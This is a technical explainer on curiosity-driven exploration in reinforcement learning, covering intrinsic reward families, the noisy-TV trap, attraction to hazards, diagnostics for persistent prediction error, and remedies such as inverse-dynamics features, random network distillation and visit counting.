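# Curiosity-driven agents drawn into noisy, distracting or hazardous states

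## What a curious agent is rewarded for

Curiosity-driven exploration is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Besides the reward for doing the task, the program gets a second reward, which it computes itself, for encountering something surprising, new or informative. The technique is old for the field but still in use. *Learning to See through Action* (2026), for instance, presents DySCOVER, a robot learning system that derives its curiosity reward from the errors of its own vision and world models. But surprising things can be useless or harmful. A curious program may stay in front of a source of pure randomness, or it may head for a place that damages it or that it cannot leave.

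### Rewards, and what happens when they are rare

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the environment is in some state (such as the position of a robot in a building), the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which may fix one action for each state or give probabilities over several. Strictly speaking, the agent receives only an observation, which may leave part of the state hidden, as Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*. The simplest treatments assume that the observation reveals the whole state.

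Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number below 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return.

All of this works well when rewards come often, but many tasks give almost none until the job is done. Such rewards are usually called sparse. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) compares the agent's task to searching for one particular cheese in a huge, maze-like supermarket. No step brings any reward or penalty, so the shopper can't tell a good direction from a bad one, and nothing stops them from walking in circles.

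The standard fallback is to explore at random. An agent following the common "ε-greedy" rule usually takes the action it currently rates best and otherwise takes a random one. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) traces the limits of this approach back to a 1990 study, in which random exploration sufficed as long as the number of states was small. To see why it stops working, suppose the reward comes only after ten particular actions in a row, with four actions to choose from each time. Random choice gets the sequence right about once in a million attempts, and with twenty actions, about once in a trillion. Until the first success, every policy the agent has tried has earned a return of zero, so the learning algorithm has no basis for preferring one to another.

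### Adding a reward for curiosity

The remedy is to give the agent something to earn in the meantime:

total reward = task reward + η × intrinsic reward

The task reward comes from the environment, for doing what the designer wants. The agent computes the intrinsic reward, or bonus, from its own observations. The weight η sets how much the bonus counts toward the total reward, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) lets it shrink during training. Adding the bonus changes only the reward. Because the bonus arrives at many steps, the total reward is no longer sparse, and Savinov and Lillicrap point out that ordinary algorithms can then learn from it.

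Adding the bonus changes the problem that the agent is solving, because the algorithm maximises the sum of the task reward and the bonus, whichever one the value comes from. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth 0.35 now. Suppose the agent could instead stay where it is and collect a weighted bonus of 0.05 at every step, for ever. That is worth 0.5, so staying is the better choice under the combined reward. The problem goes away if the bonus shrinks as the place becomes familiar, which is why Caron and colleagues want bonuses that fade to zero once the agent understands the local dynamics.

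Whether a bonus fades depends on what it measures. Many bonuses measure something about the agent's dynamics model, also called a world model, which learns to predict the next observation from the current observation and the action. For example, when a robot pushes a cup, the model predicts the next camera image. The distance between the predicted and actual images is the prediction error, which the agent uses to correct the model.

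A good dynamics model is useful in itself because an agent can test a plan in it before acting. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) notes that small errors in the model compound over the length of a plan, and that training a model on experience collected by a random policy is wasteful. A designer may therefore want curiosity either to find a rare task reward sooner or to gather better training data for the model. A curiosity bonus can work well for one of these purposes and badly for the other.

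### Two reasons for a wrong prediction

An agent's prediction can be wrong because the agent has not learned enough or because what it is predicting is random. Much of the difficulty with curiosity arises when the curiosity bonus does not distinguish between these two causes.

Uncertainty due to randomness in the environment is called aleatoric. The standard example, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) also use in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, is a coin toss. Even the best possible model can only give the odds of heads and tails, no matter how much it is trained. Uncertainty due to lack of data is called epistemic. Their example is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure about this as about the coin, but can find the answer in a dictionary.

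An agent may forecast a fifty-fifty chance because it lacks knowledge or because the outcome is random, and the forecast alone does not show which. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this for a coin of unknown bias. Averaging over every possible bias, with no idea which is right, gives a probability of one half for heads, the same as knowing that the coin is fair. To tell the two cases apart, an agent needs further evidence, such as a record of whether its predictions are improving, or a second model to compare with the first.

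The distinction is less clear than the coin and dictionary examples suggest, because it depends on what the learner can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes of object that overlap too much to tell apart when the learner measures one feature, but separate when it measures a second. A flickering panel may be noise to a robot with only a camera but perfectly predictable to one that also reads the signal driving the panel.

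The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data removes, is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a world with one hidden bit and two places to look. At the first place, every observation is a fair coin flip unrelated to the bit. At the second, the observation equals the bit. A learner that samples only the first place never learns anything about the second, however much data it collects, while a single look at the second place removes all the doubt. A passive learner can therefore remain uncertain forever, but an agent that chooses where to go can get the missing observation, provided that it is rewarded for going there and not for watching coin flips.

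### Where artificial curiosity came from

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber first published the basic idea in 1990. Two conference papers followed in 1991, one setting out the idea and the other correcting it. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed rewarding the agent whenever its world model's predictions were wrong. The agent was supposed to seek out situations it predicted badly and learn from them, so that its errors would shrink and the reward with them. It would then get "bored" and move on to something it could not yet predict.

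In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) observed that in a partly random environment, an agent rewarded for prediction errors would concentrate on whatever was "inherently unpredictable", collecting reward even though its model could not be expected to improve. He proposed rewarding the improvement instead. A separate module learned to estimate how reliable the model's predictions were, and the agent's bonus was the change in that estimate, added to any reward from outside.

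The experiment used a two-dimensional world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic, and measured how well the model predicted the deterministic part. The model's error fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because the curious agent soon found the states where it could still learn something and spent its time there. Random search was the only comparison, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from rewarding improvement, or how much the older reward for error would have achieved in the same world.

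Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, described the first of the two schemes as resting on the optimistic assumption that a model will improve wherever its error is high. This assumption can fail when the error comes from randomness. It can also fail when the model is too weak to learn a real pattern, because the error stays high and the agent keeps being rewarded for it. An agent may therefore get stuck in one spot because its model is limited, even if its surroundings are regular.

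### The families of intrinsic reward

Most later bonuses belong to one of five families:

- Prediction error: the agent earns more where its dynamics model predicts badly.
- Novelty: the agent earns more in states that it has seldom or never visited, however predictable they are.
- Learning progress: the agent earns the fall in prediction error from one version of its model to the next.
- Information gain: the agent earns more when an observation changes its beliefs about how the environment works.
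- Disagreement: the agent trains several models on the same experience and earns more where their predictions differ.

These kinds of reward overlap. Caron and colleagues cite a result that bonuses based on counting visits amount to a form of information gain for an agent that keeps a statistical model of what it has observed. The choice between novelty and information gain can still matter in practice. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) reports that agents explored more thoroughly when rewarded for information gain than for novelty, both in small worlds where the agent could keep a table of every state and in worlds that needed a neural world model.

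The research agenda *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a simple and reasonable starting rule that novelty and prediction error are prone to "noise-staring", while learning progress is not. The rule leaves open whether a reward that avoids noise also leads the agent to the most useful evidence, and opinions on this differ. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) treats information gain as the theoretically optimal objective for a curious agent. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) are more cautious about every family of rewards they examine, including information gain.

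The main example is a machine with an alarm that may ring once, at a time the agent cannot know in advance, or never. At startup the agent must choose between two permanent modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. Play keeps the display on, and it responds to button presses with random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule that generates them, so watching the display teaches it nothing. The agent can observe the alarm in either mode, so it loses no information that matters by choosing inspection.

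An agent rewarded for the surprise of each observation still scores highest by skipping inspection, whatever the discount factor. The same is true under a particular bonus for rarely seen observations, once the scoring covers 64 steps or more. Viteri and colleagues proved this about the best policies under each reward, so a stronger learning algorithm would only find the wrong choice more reliably. Rewarding information gain works better, but not in every version. If the agent considers a finite set of possible worlds, gives each a nonzero initial probability, and adds up its information gain without discounting, a more informative policy always scores higher. Other versions can reward a drawn-out series of small discoveries more than complete information at once. The alarm machine is an artificial case built to expose the gap, so it proves that the gap exists but doesn't show how often a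 designer will run into it.

### Noise and hazards

The display on that machine is harmless, and an agent that watches it loses only time. Researchers call this kind of trap a "noisy TV", after a thought experiment about a television that jumps to a random channel at every press of the remote control. Because the agent cannot learn to predict the randomness, watching it keeps producing intrinsic reward, and the agent stays. The other failure is attraction to hazards, which a fix for the noisy TV does not necessarily prevent.

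A bonus from any of the five families may reward a wheeled robot for driving off the top of a staircase it has never gone down. The fall would be new to the robot, and its model would predict it badly at first but improve a good deal afterwards, because falling is regular and quite learnable. Even a bonus that filters out noise perfectly would therefore not filter out the fall. Damage counts against the plan only if the task reward includes a penalty for it, and an agent that learns only from experience has to fall before it can learn about the penalty.

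Removing curiosity does not make a robot safe either. Amin and colleagues warn that random exploration can lead an agent to repeat unsafe actions, particularly in robotics. A curious agent, however, seeks out what it has not yet tried. In the 2005 review, Schmidhuber acknowledged the danger that "curiosity may kill the cat" but set it aside, assuming that building a world model is good.

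## Find out why the agent is stuck

When a curious agent stays in one place, makes no progress on its task and still receives a high bonus, its model is making prediction errors that don't go away. Randomness is the best-known cause, but the errors can also persist because the model is too small, lacks information or is badly trained. Each cause needs a different fix. For example, a larger network can't predict a coin flip any better, and if the learning rate is bad, correcting it works better than changing the type of bonus.

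### Why the bonus never runs out

Take the simplest bonus, the squared prediction error. For one state and one action, call the next observation X, its mean μ, and the model's prediction p. The error X − p is the sum of X − μ and μ − p. Squaring that sum and averaging over everything that might happen gives

expected squared error = (μ − p)² + variance of X

The cross term drops out because deviations from a mean average to zero, and p is already fixed when X is observed. The term (μ − p)² measures the gap between the model's prediction and the best possible one, which training can close. The variance of X is a property of the environment, so it stays the same however long the agent trains. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as this variance and counts all remaining uncertainty as epistemic.

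*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) splits the reducible part of the error into bias and scatter by considering what the same model would predict after training on many different histories. Bias is how far off the average of those predictions is, and scatter is how much they vary between histories. More data reduces the scatter, so a curious agent should look for places where the scatter is large. But the agent observes only the total error, which can be large where the scatter is small.

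For example, suppose an agent can stand on a tile or walk down a corridor. While the agent is on the tile, the tile shows 0 or 1 with equal probability at each time step, regardless of what came before. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whichever digit comes up. A model that predicts 0.9 has a higher average error, 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41, and training removes only the 0.16.

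The corridor is regular, and the model learns it quickly. Its squared error is 1 on the first pass, 0.5 on the next, then 0.25, and so on, halving each time. Suppose that a pass takes one time step and that moving between the tile and the corridor takes none. However often the agent walks the corridor, the total bonus stays below 2:

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … < 2

At a discount factor of 0.99, staying on the tile for ever is worth

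0.25 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.25 / (1 − 0.99) = 25

So the tile is worth more than twelve times as much as the corridor, even though there is nothing to learn from it after the first few flips. The agent's best plan is to walk the corridor twice, for rewards of 1 and 0.5, and then move to the tile for good, because a third pass would give no more reward than the tile does and later passes would give less. That plan is worth about 26 and leaves the corridor half-learned.

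Lowering the discount factor reduces the tile's value but doesn't change the agent's plan, since at any discount factor the corridor is worth walking only while its reward is above 0.25 per step. A better learning algorithm doesn't help either, because it finds the tile sooner.

Measuring the error differently doesn't help either. Many agents use the surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) points out that this bonus settles at the entropy of the outcome, not at zero, even with unlimited experience. For a fair coin the entropy is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms), so the tile would give the agent a bonus of about 0.69 per step forever. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) concluded more generally that even an agent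 with a perfect dynamics model will seek out the transitions with the highest entropy. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), which is about agents built on language models, still treats this as the well-known difficulty with rewarding surprise.

The same thing happens with images. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained a network on pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was followed by the identical image, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. A network trained on squared error could not reduce its error on the random pairs, so a bonus based on that error would have stayed much higher for them than for the predictable pairs.

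That test involved no agent. Bhaskara and Wang put one in a grid of 30 by 30 cells that resembles a larger version of the tile and the corridor. Each cell in one half has its own fixed pattern of 200 binary pixels, while in the other half every pixel is set by a new coin flip at each visit. The agent rewarded for prediction error had almost stopped visiting the learnable half within the first few thousand of 35,000 steps. Its model's final error on the learnable patterns, measured as a distance, averaged 7.11, against 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. Predicting 0.5 for every pixel would give 7.07, so the curious agent's model had learned practically nothing about the learnable half.

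### Four sources of error and their signs

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards, Storkey and Klimov, 2018) lists four sources of prediction error: too little data, random outcomes, a model that cannot fit what it has to predict, and optimisation that fails to find a good model. OpenAI's web article on the same work, *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, leaves out failed optimisation. It describes error from too little data as useful, because it indicates that an experience is new, and attributes the noisy TV problem to randomness and unsuitable models.

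A designer needs more than the average bonus per step to tell the sources apart. That average can stay high in a healthy run, because an agent that keeps finding new rooms keeps making new errors. A better method is to save a fixed set of transitions from different parts of the environment, then regularly measure the model's error on each one and count the agent's visits to each place. Bhaskara and Wang tracked learning in a similar way, querying their model on all 450 learnable cells every 100 steps.

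When the agent lacks data, the error is high in places it has rarely visited and falls once it goes there. The corridor is an example, with errors of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. This case needs no fix, although a high bonus early in training can look alarming.

When outcomes are random, the model's error levels off above zero and stays there however often the agent returns. In a simulator, the designer can confirm the cause by returning to exactly the same state, taking the same action a few hundred times and measuring how far the outcomes spread around their average. The simulator must draw new random numbers each time, or it will repeat the same outcome. The spread estimates the variance of X, which is the lowest average squared error any model can reach. For the tile, it is about 0.25. If the model's squared error is also about 0.25, the model has nothing left to learn there, but if the error is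 0.41, better training could still remove 0.16. A physical robot can't return to exactly the same state, so its designer has to compare logged situations that are nearly alike, which gives a rougher estimate.

Prediction error also levels off when the model cannot fit the transitions, so the error curve alone does not distinguish this problem from noise. Repeating the same action from the same state does. If the model is the problem, the outcomes will be identical or vary much less than its error would suggest. Its errors will usually follow a pattern too, such as always placing a door slightly too far to the left. If a larger network trained on the same logged data reaches a lower error on held-out transitions, the original network was too small.

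Bhaskara and Wang note that when a model has limited capacity, a better model would have removed some of the error that remains at the end of training. They regard steering the agent away from places with such error as an efficient use of the capacity it has. That is reasonable if the model won't change. A designer who can still enlarge the model should first check whether doing so reduces the error, because otherwise the agent will learn to avoid regular parts of its world.

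Failed optimisation means that the network could represent the right answer but training did not find it. The error then settles at a level that depends on things that should not matter much, such as the random seed or the learning rate, and the same network retrained from scratch on the same data may do much better. Another sign is that the error for a place falls, then rises again while the agent is elsewhere. This means the network is forgetting what it learned, so the old place starts to produce a bonus again. Bhaskara and Wang warn that a bonus computed only from the latest transition gives the agent no incentive to prevent this forgetting.

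These signs can overlap, since a small network in a noisy room will show several at once. The quick checks are still worth doing before replacing the bonus.

### Noise in a place, noise on demand and apparent noise

Once randomness is the likely cause, the next step is to find its source. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on with a remote control, and current noise tests usually include both. Noise that is always present in one place, like the coin tile, keeps the agent there, so a map of its visits will show a cluster. The agent can produce action-triggered noise anywhere, so the map may look normal while a count of its actions shows that it chooses one far more often than the rest.

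If noise is equally strong everywhere and adds the same amount c to the bonus at every step, it adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy in a task without an end, so the best policy stays the same. In practice, the noise can still hide the smaller, useful differences between places. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent can also collect more of a constant bonus by not reaching it.

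Jarrett and colleagues compared several kinds of noise in one small maze. The agent's only reward was a bonus for errors in predicting a learned summary of the next observation, and it saw only a five-by-five patch of squares. Four movable blocks stood along the route, and a marker behind each recorded the agent's progress. Without noise, the agent reached all four markers. When the blocks drifted at random, it hardly got beyond the first two. It also did badly when a layer of random pixels covered about a quarter of all frames, which the researchers attributed to the noise outweighing everything else in the picture. The failure was clearest when random pixels appeared only if the agent chose to do nothing. It got stuck at once, choosing that action endlessly. Each setting had only three training runs, but the failure was obvious.

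Agents can get stuck this way even when nobody has added a source of noise such as a television. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) describes a prediction-error agent trained to find goals in three-dimensional mazes, where one of the nine available actions fired a weapon. The agent learned to keep firing because the shots changed the picture in ways its model could not predict. In the Atari game Bank Heist, banks reappear in random places and bombs go off unpredictably, so an agent can similarly keep its bonus high by entering and leaving mazes and dropping bombs. In tests by Jarrett and colleagues, the prediction-error agent made little progress in that game even when its reward included the game's own score.

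Attraction to something unpredictable can also raise the score, so a good score does not prove that the agent is ignoring noise. OpenAI reported that a curious agent played the Atari game Bowling better than agents trained on the game's points. This was apparently because the scoreboard flashed in a hard-to-predict way after a strike, which happened to reward the agent for playing well.

Apparent noise is the hardest kind to diagnose. Suppose the coin tile is replaced with one that strictly alternates between 0 and 1, and the model's only input is the agent's position. If the agent arrives at irregular times, half of the digits it sees are 0 and half are 1. The model's best prediction is then 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25, so the bonus is the same as for the coin. Adding the previous digit to the input would reduce the error to zero, but using a larger network without that input would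 not reduce it at all.

Apparent noise can also look random in the repetition test described above, depending on what the designer repeats. Returning to the same position gives different digits, so the tile looks random, but restoring the full state of the simulator, including the digit now showing, gives the same next digit every time. The test is therefore worth running both ways. If the outcomes vary for the same model input but not for the same full state, the model lacks information. If the designer cannot reset the environment, the nearest substitute is to retrain the model with more inputs, such as the last few frames or another sensor, and see whether the error falls.

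Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that extra inputs tend to lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data. An agent given a second camera may therefore have a larger error at first, and the designer has to wait for the error to level off before judging whether the camera helped.

### Two traps from 2018

Two experiments from 2018 made the noisy TV a standard concern. Both used plain prediction-error bonuses, which researchers have since modified in many ways, so the results are more useful as history than as a measure of current methods.

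Burda and colleagues had run curious agents on a large collection of games without noticing a problem with noise, so they built an environment to provoke one. They started with a nine-room 3D maze made in the Unity game engine. The agent began in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Its task reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent never found the goal with the task reward alone, but with a curiosity bonus added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

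The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. They tried two versions of the bonus. One was based on predicting a fixed random network's output for the next image, and the other on predicting features from a network trained to identify which action the agent had taken. The television drastically slowed learning with both versions, though some runs still reached the goal consistently with enough training.

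Those late successes do not contradict the sum for the coin tile, which left out the task reward and described the best plan rather than the course of training. In the maze, an agent that occasionally tries random actions may still stumble on the goal, and from then on the task reward counts too. Whether it outweighs the curiosity reward depends on the size of each. A trapped agent may therefore look merely slow, and a few successful runs do not rule out a trap.

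The trap in Montezuma's Revenge was unintended. In this Atari game, the player collects keys and avoids enemies in a network of rooms, and points are so sparse that researchers use the game to test exploration. The game is almost entirely deterministic, so experimenters use sticky actions to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves. With sticky actions, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. OpenAI had expected curiosity to drive the agent to discover rooms, but *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* reports that the prediction-error agent moved back and forth between two rooms.

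The doorway explains why. Suppose the agent tries to step through, and with probability q the game repeats an earlier action that keeps it where it is. The next picture shows one room or the other, and the best prediction is a blend of the two. The squared error that remains is, on average,

q(1 − q) × (distance between the two pictures)²

With q = 0.1 the factor is only 0.09, but at the doorway the whole screen changes from one room to the next, so the distance is large. In the middle of a room, the same slip moves the player's figure by only a few pixels and causes hardly any error. Sticky actions are equally likely everywhere, yet they make the doorway far more rewarding than other places. A designer looking for traps should therefore check where a small random slip has a large visible effect, as well as where the environment is obviously random.

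The oscillating agent scored 400 points. An agent using random network distillation, which rewards the agent for its errors in predicting a fixed random network's output from the current observation, scored 8,152. OpenAI gives the average human score as about 4,700.

The gap in scores alone doesn't prove that sticky actions were the cause, since the two bonuses also differ in other ways. Jarrett and colleagues later ran a newer prediction-error agent on the game both without sticky actions and with them at a probability of 0.1. The agent explored well without sticky actions, but with them it stopped making progress almost immediately when the bonus was its only reward, and did only slightly better when the game's points counted too.

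## Change what the agent has to predict

If the checks suggest that randomness is the cause, the simplest remedy is to keep the bonus for error or novelty and change its target. The agent can predict a summary of the next image, or it can stop predicting the future and judge only how familiar the present is. Every summary discards information, so these remedies all depend on a guess about which parts of the observation matter. Hou and colleagues consider this a weakness of the field. They think most methods that resist noise need either strong assumptions about the states or a very large amount of data.

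### Keep only what the agent affects

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical agent that keeps watching leaves move in a breeze because it can't predict their movement, even though the movement doesn't affect it. The paper divides everything that can change an observation into what the agent controls, what it can't control but is affected by (such as a vehicle driven by someone else), and what it neither controls nor is affected by (such as the leaves). A good summary of the observation would include the first two and leave out the third.

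The method learns its summary from a side task, which is to work out the agent's action from the images before and after it. It has three parts:

1. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. The experiments used 288.
2. An inverse model takes the features of two successive images and guesses which action came between them. Its mistakes train both the inverse model and the encoder.
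3. A forward model takes the features of the first image and the action, and predicts the features of the second image. The bonus is its squared error times a constant.

The digit on the coin tile changes at random whatever the agent does, so it doesn't help predict the action, and training doesn't push the encoder to keep it. Once the features no longer include the digit, the forward model has nothing random left to predict and the tile's bonus falls to zero.

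However, the guessing task doesn't force the encoder to drop the digit, so the filtering needs to be tested. Pathak and colleagues filled 40% of the agent's view with white noise in a 3D maze where the only reward was at the goal, about 270 steps away. The agent with inverse-dynamics features still scored perfectly. A version that predicted pixels did much worse, although it had solved the same maze without the noise.

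The filter fails when the agent can trigger the noise. Suppose the tile now has a button, and the digit changes to a new random one only when the agent presses it. A changed digit now shows that the agent pressed the button, so the encoder learns to keep the digit. The forward model still can't predict the next digit. If the digit itself is the feature, pressing the button forever gives the agent as much reward as standing on the original tile. The agent controls when the digit changes but not what it changes to, and the features do not separate the two. The television with a remote control in the maze described earlier is an example of the same weakness.

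Burda and colleagues warn that inverse-dynamics features may also omit important things that the agent can't affect immediately. The vehicle with another driver is one example, because its position reveals little about what the agent has just done. Another would be a lift that arrives half a minute after the agent calls it. The arrival may be very useful to the agent, but the agent was only waiting between the images recorded just before and after it.

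Learning the features may not help much. Burda and colleagues also tried an encoder with fixed random weights, which keeps an arbitrary mixture of the image's contents. Without task reward, the agent with inverse-dynamics features outscored the one with random features in only 55% of 48 Atari games. Both usually beat an agent that acted at random. The learned features did seem to transfer better to new levels of Super Mario Bros., while predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere.

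### Predict a fixed function of the present

Random network distillation also uses a random network, but the agent no longer has to predict what happens next. The procedure is:

1. Create a target network with random weights and never train it. It turns any observation x into a list of numbers, f(x).
2. Create a second network, the predictor, whose output g(x) has the same length.
3. At each step, give the new observation to both networks and pay the agent the squared distance between their outputs.
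4. Train the predictor on the observations the agent has collected, so that the distance shrinks for observations like them.

bonus = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's outputs have no meaning, but a large error in predicting them suggests that the observation is new, because a network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* tested this on handwritten digits by training the predictor on many images of 0 and a varying number of images of another digit. The predictor's error on unseen images of the other digit fell as the number of training images of that digit increased.

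A frozen target can't adapt to the scale of its inputs, so the agent subtracts a running mean from each input, divides by a running standard deviation and clips the result to between −5 and 5. Without this step, the target's output may vary little between observations, and the bonus would then carry little information.

The argument for the method is that its target is deterministic. The same observation always gives the same f(x), so there is no aleatoric error. The designer can also give both networks the same architecture, which guarantees that the predictor can represent the target. Of the four sources of error, only too little data and failed optimisation remain.

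The method works on the coin tile because there are only two observations, 0 and 1, and after some visits the predictor matches the target on both. It also works at the doorway in Montezuma's Revenge, since the images of both rooms are familiar. The agent that moved back and forth between two rooms had nearly the same set-up, including random features, but it had to predict the features of the next image from the current image and the action. With random network distillation and no task reward, agents consistently found more than half of the game's rooms.

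The random network distillation bonus ignores the environment's dynamics, which is a drawback when the purpose of curiosity is to train a world model. Jarrett and colleagues class the method with those that depend purely on how often something has occurred. Suppose a familiar room contains a lever that the agent has never pulled, and pulling it moves the agent to another familiar room. The agent gets no bonus for discovering this shortcut because it has already seen both rooms.

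### A screen that never repeats

A deterministic target removes the randomness in the answer for a given image. It does nothing about the number of different images. Replace the tile's single digit with a screen of 10 random bits, all drawn afresh at every step. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible images, and the expected number of different ones among the first 100 is

1,024 × (1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰) ≈ 95

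In random network distillation, a noisy screen can keep producing a novelty bonus because it keeps showing new images. The target network gives each image a fixed output, but the predictor has been trained on hardly any of these images, so it predicts their outputs poorly.

The effect is easiest to calculate for count-based bonuses, the simplest kind of novelty reward. The agent keeps a count n of how often it has seen each observation and receives a bonus that falls as n rises, usually 1/n or 1/√n. The table gives the average 1/√n at three points during a long stay in front of the screen.

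| Random bits on the screen | Possible images | 100th look | 1,000th look | 10,000th look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Counting works well with one bit, which is the original coin tile. With 10 bits, the bonus hardly falls during the first hundred looks. Once the agent has seen every image many times, the bonus is roughly the square root of the ratio of images to looks. It therefore takes about 100,000 looks to fall to 0.1 with 10 bits and about 100 million with 20, while the corridor's bonus takes only 100 passes. In principle the screen's bonus does fade, unlike the coin tile's under a prediction-error bonus, but training will often end first. The noisy cells in Bhaskara and Wang's grid had 200 random pixels each, which makes about 10⁶⁰ possible images.

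These numbers help to explain why researchers disagree about counting. Pathak and colleagues state that bonuses based on visit counts fall into the same trap as prediction error. Mavor-Parker and colleagues cite evidence that count-based methods reliably avoid noisy TVs in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds, but add that counting is not feasible when there are very many distinct states. The noise in such a grid world can be mild. *RIDE* (2020) uses a "noisy TV" that is a ball, which changes to a random colour whenever the agent performs a particular action. A ball with a few possible colours creates only a few versions of each scene, so the agent soon sees each version often enough for its bonus to shrink. When a count-based method passes a noise test, designers should therefore check how many different images the noise could produce.

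In a camera-based environment the agent almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would be 1 even without noise. Pseudo-counts get round this with a density model, which estimates how probable each observation is, given what the agent has seen so far. Let ρ be the model's probability for an observation, and ρ′ its probability after training on that observation once more. If these were simple frequencies, N/T and (N + 1)/(T + 1), solving for N would give

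N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

The agent treats this N, the pseudo-count, as a visit count. An observation gets a low count if seeing it greatly raises the density model's estimate of its probability. An observation the agent has never seen can still get a high count if it resembles earlier ones. A noisy screen can therefore lose its novelty quickly, but only if the model treats different bursts of static as similar.

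The predictor in random network distillation also generalises, so not every new random image gives the agent the full curiosity reward. If both networks were linear, 11 suitably different images would be enough to determine the target's output for all 1,024. If the target gave every image an unrelated random output, each image would give the full reward until the agent had seen it. Real networks fall somewhere in between. In a comparison, Jarrett and colleagues credit random network distillation with handling both ordinary and action-triggered noise. This is plausible when the images repeat or the predictor generalises across them, but not for every screen.

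A predictor that generalises too much hides real novelty. In *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained the predictor on points around a circle, then measured its error inside the circle, well away from any training point. The error there was often as low as on the circle, so an agent would have treated unvisited states as familiar. The original RND paper had considered this risk and concluded from the digit experiment that ordinary training does not generalise that far.

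Jeong and colleagues trace the problem to the match between the two networks, because the target varies mostly in ways that the predictor can easily extrapolate. They replace the target with a set of cosine waves of random frequency and phase, and a single setting determines how quickly the waves vary between neighbouring inputs. A faster-varying target is harder to predict for inputs unlike those already seen, and the new version improved results on Atari games and robot manipulation tasks. The same change should also make random images harder to predict, so in a noisy environment, faster variation probably makes the agent more sensitive to new places but less resistant to noise.

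*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that random network distillation detects only large changes in the state, and that small ones are almost invisible to it. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, the bonus rose sharply when the agent picked up certain objects. If a task depends on something small, such as a warning light, it is worth plotting the bonus as the light changes before relying on the method.

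### Count only what the agent controls

When counting fails because there are too many different images, the agent can count visits to its own position instead. The tile is then a single place, so a bonus of 1/√n falls to 0.1 after 100 steps there, whatever the screen shows. This also works for action-triggered noise, because pressing a button doesn't move the agent.

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, base their count on the part of the state that the agent controls. For an action that the agent has taken N times in such a state, the novelty part of the reward is proportional to

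tanh²(1/√(N + 1))

which is close to 1/N when N is large. One of their two test worlds is a grid of 10 by 10 cells where the agent has to catch butterflies that move at random. The agent's own position has 100 possible values. Adding the position of one butterfly would raise the number of states to 10,000, and a second butterfly would raise it to a million, so the butterflies alone could keep producing new states. But a count of position alone could not tell a cell with a butterfly from an empty one, so it would give the agent no help with noticing what it is there to catch.

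Savinov and colleagues tested a hand-made version of the idea as a check on their own method. This version divided a maze into cells and rewarded the agent for visiting as many as possible in each episode. It did well in many tasks, but it relied on the agent's exact coordinates from the simulator, which the other agents could not access. A robot with a reliable position sensor could use the same bonus.

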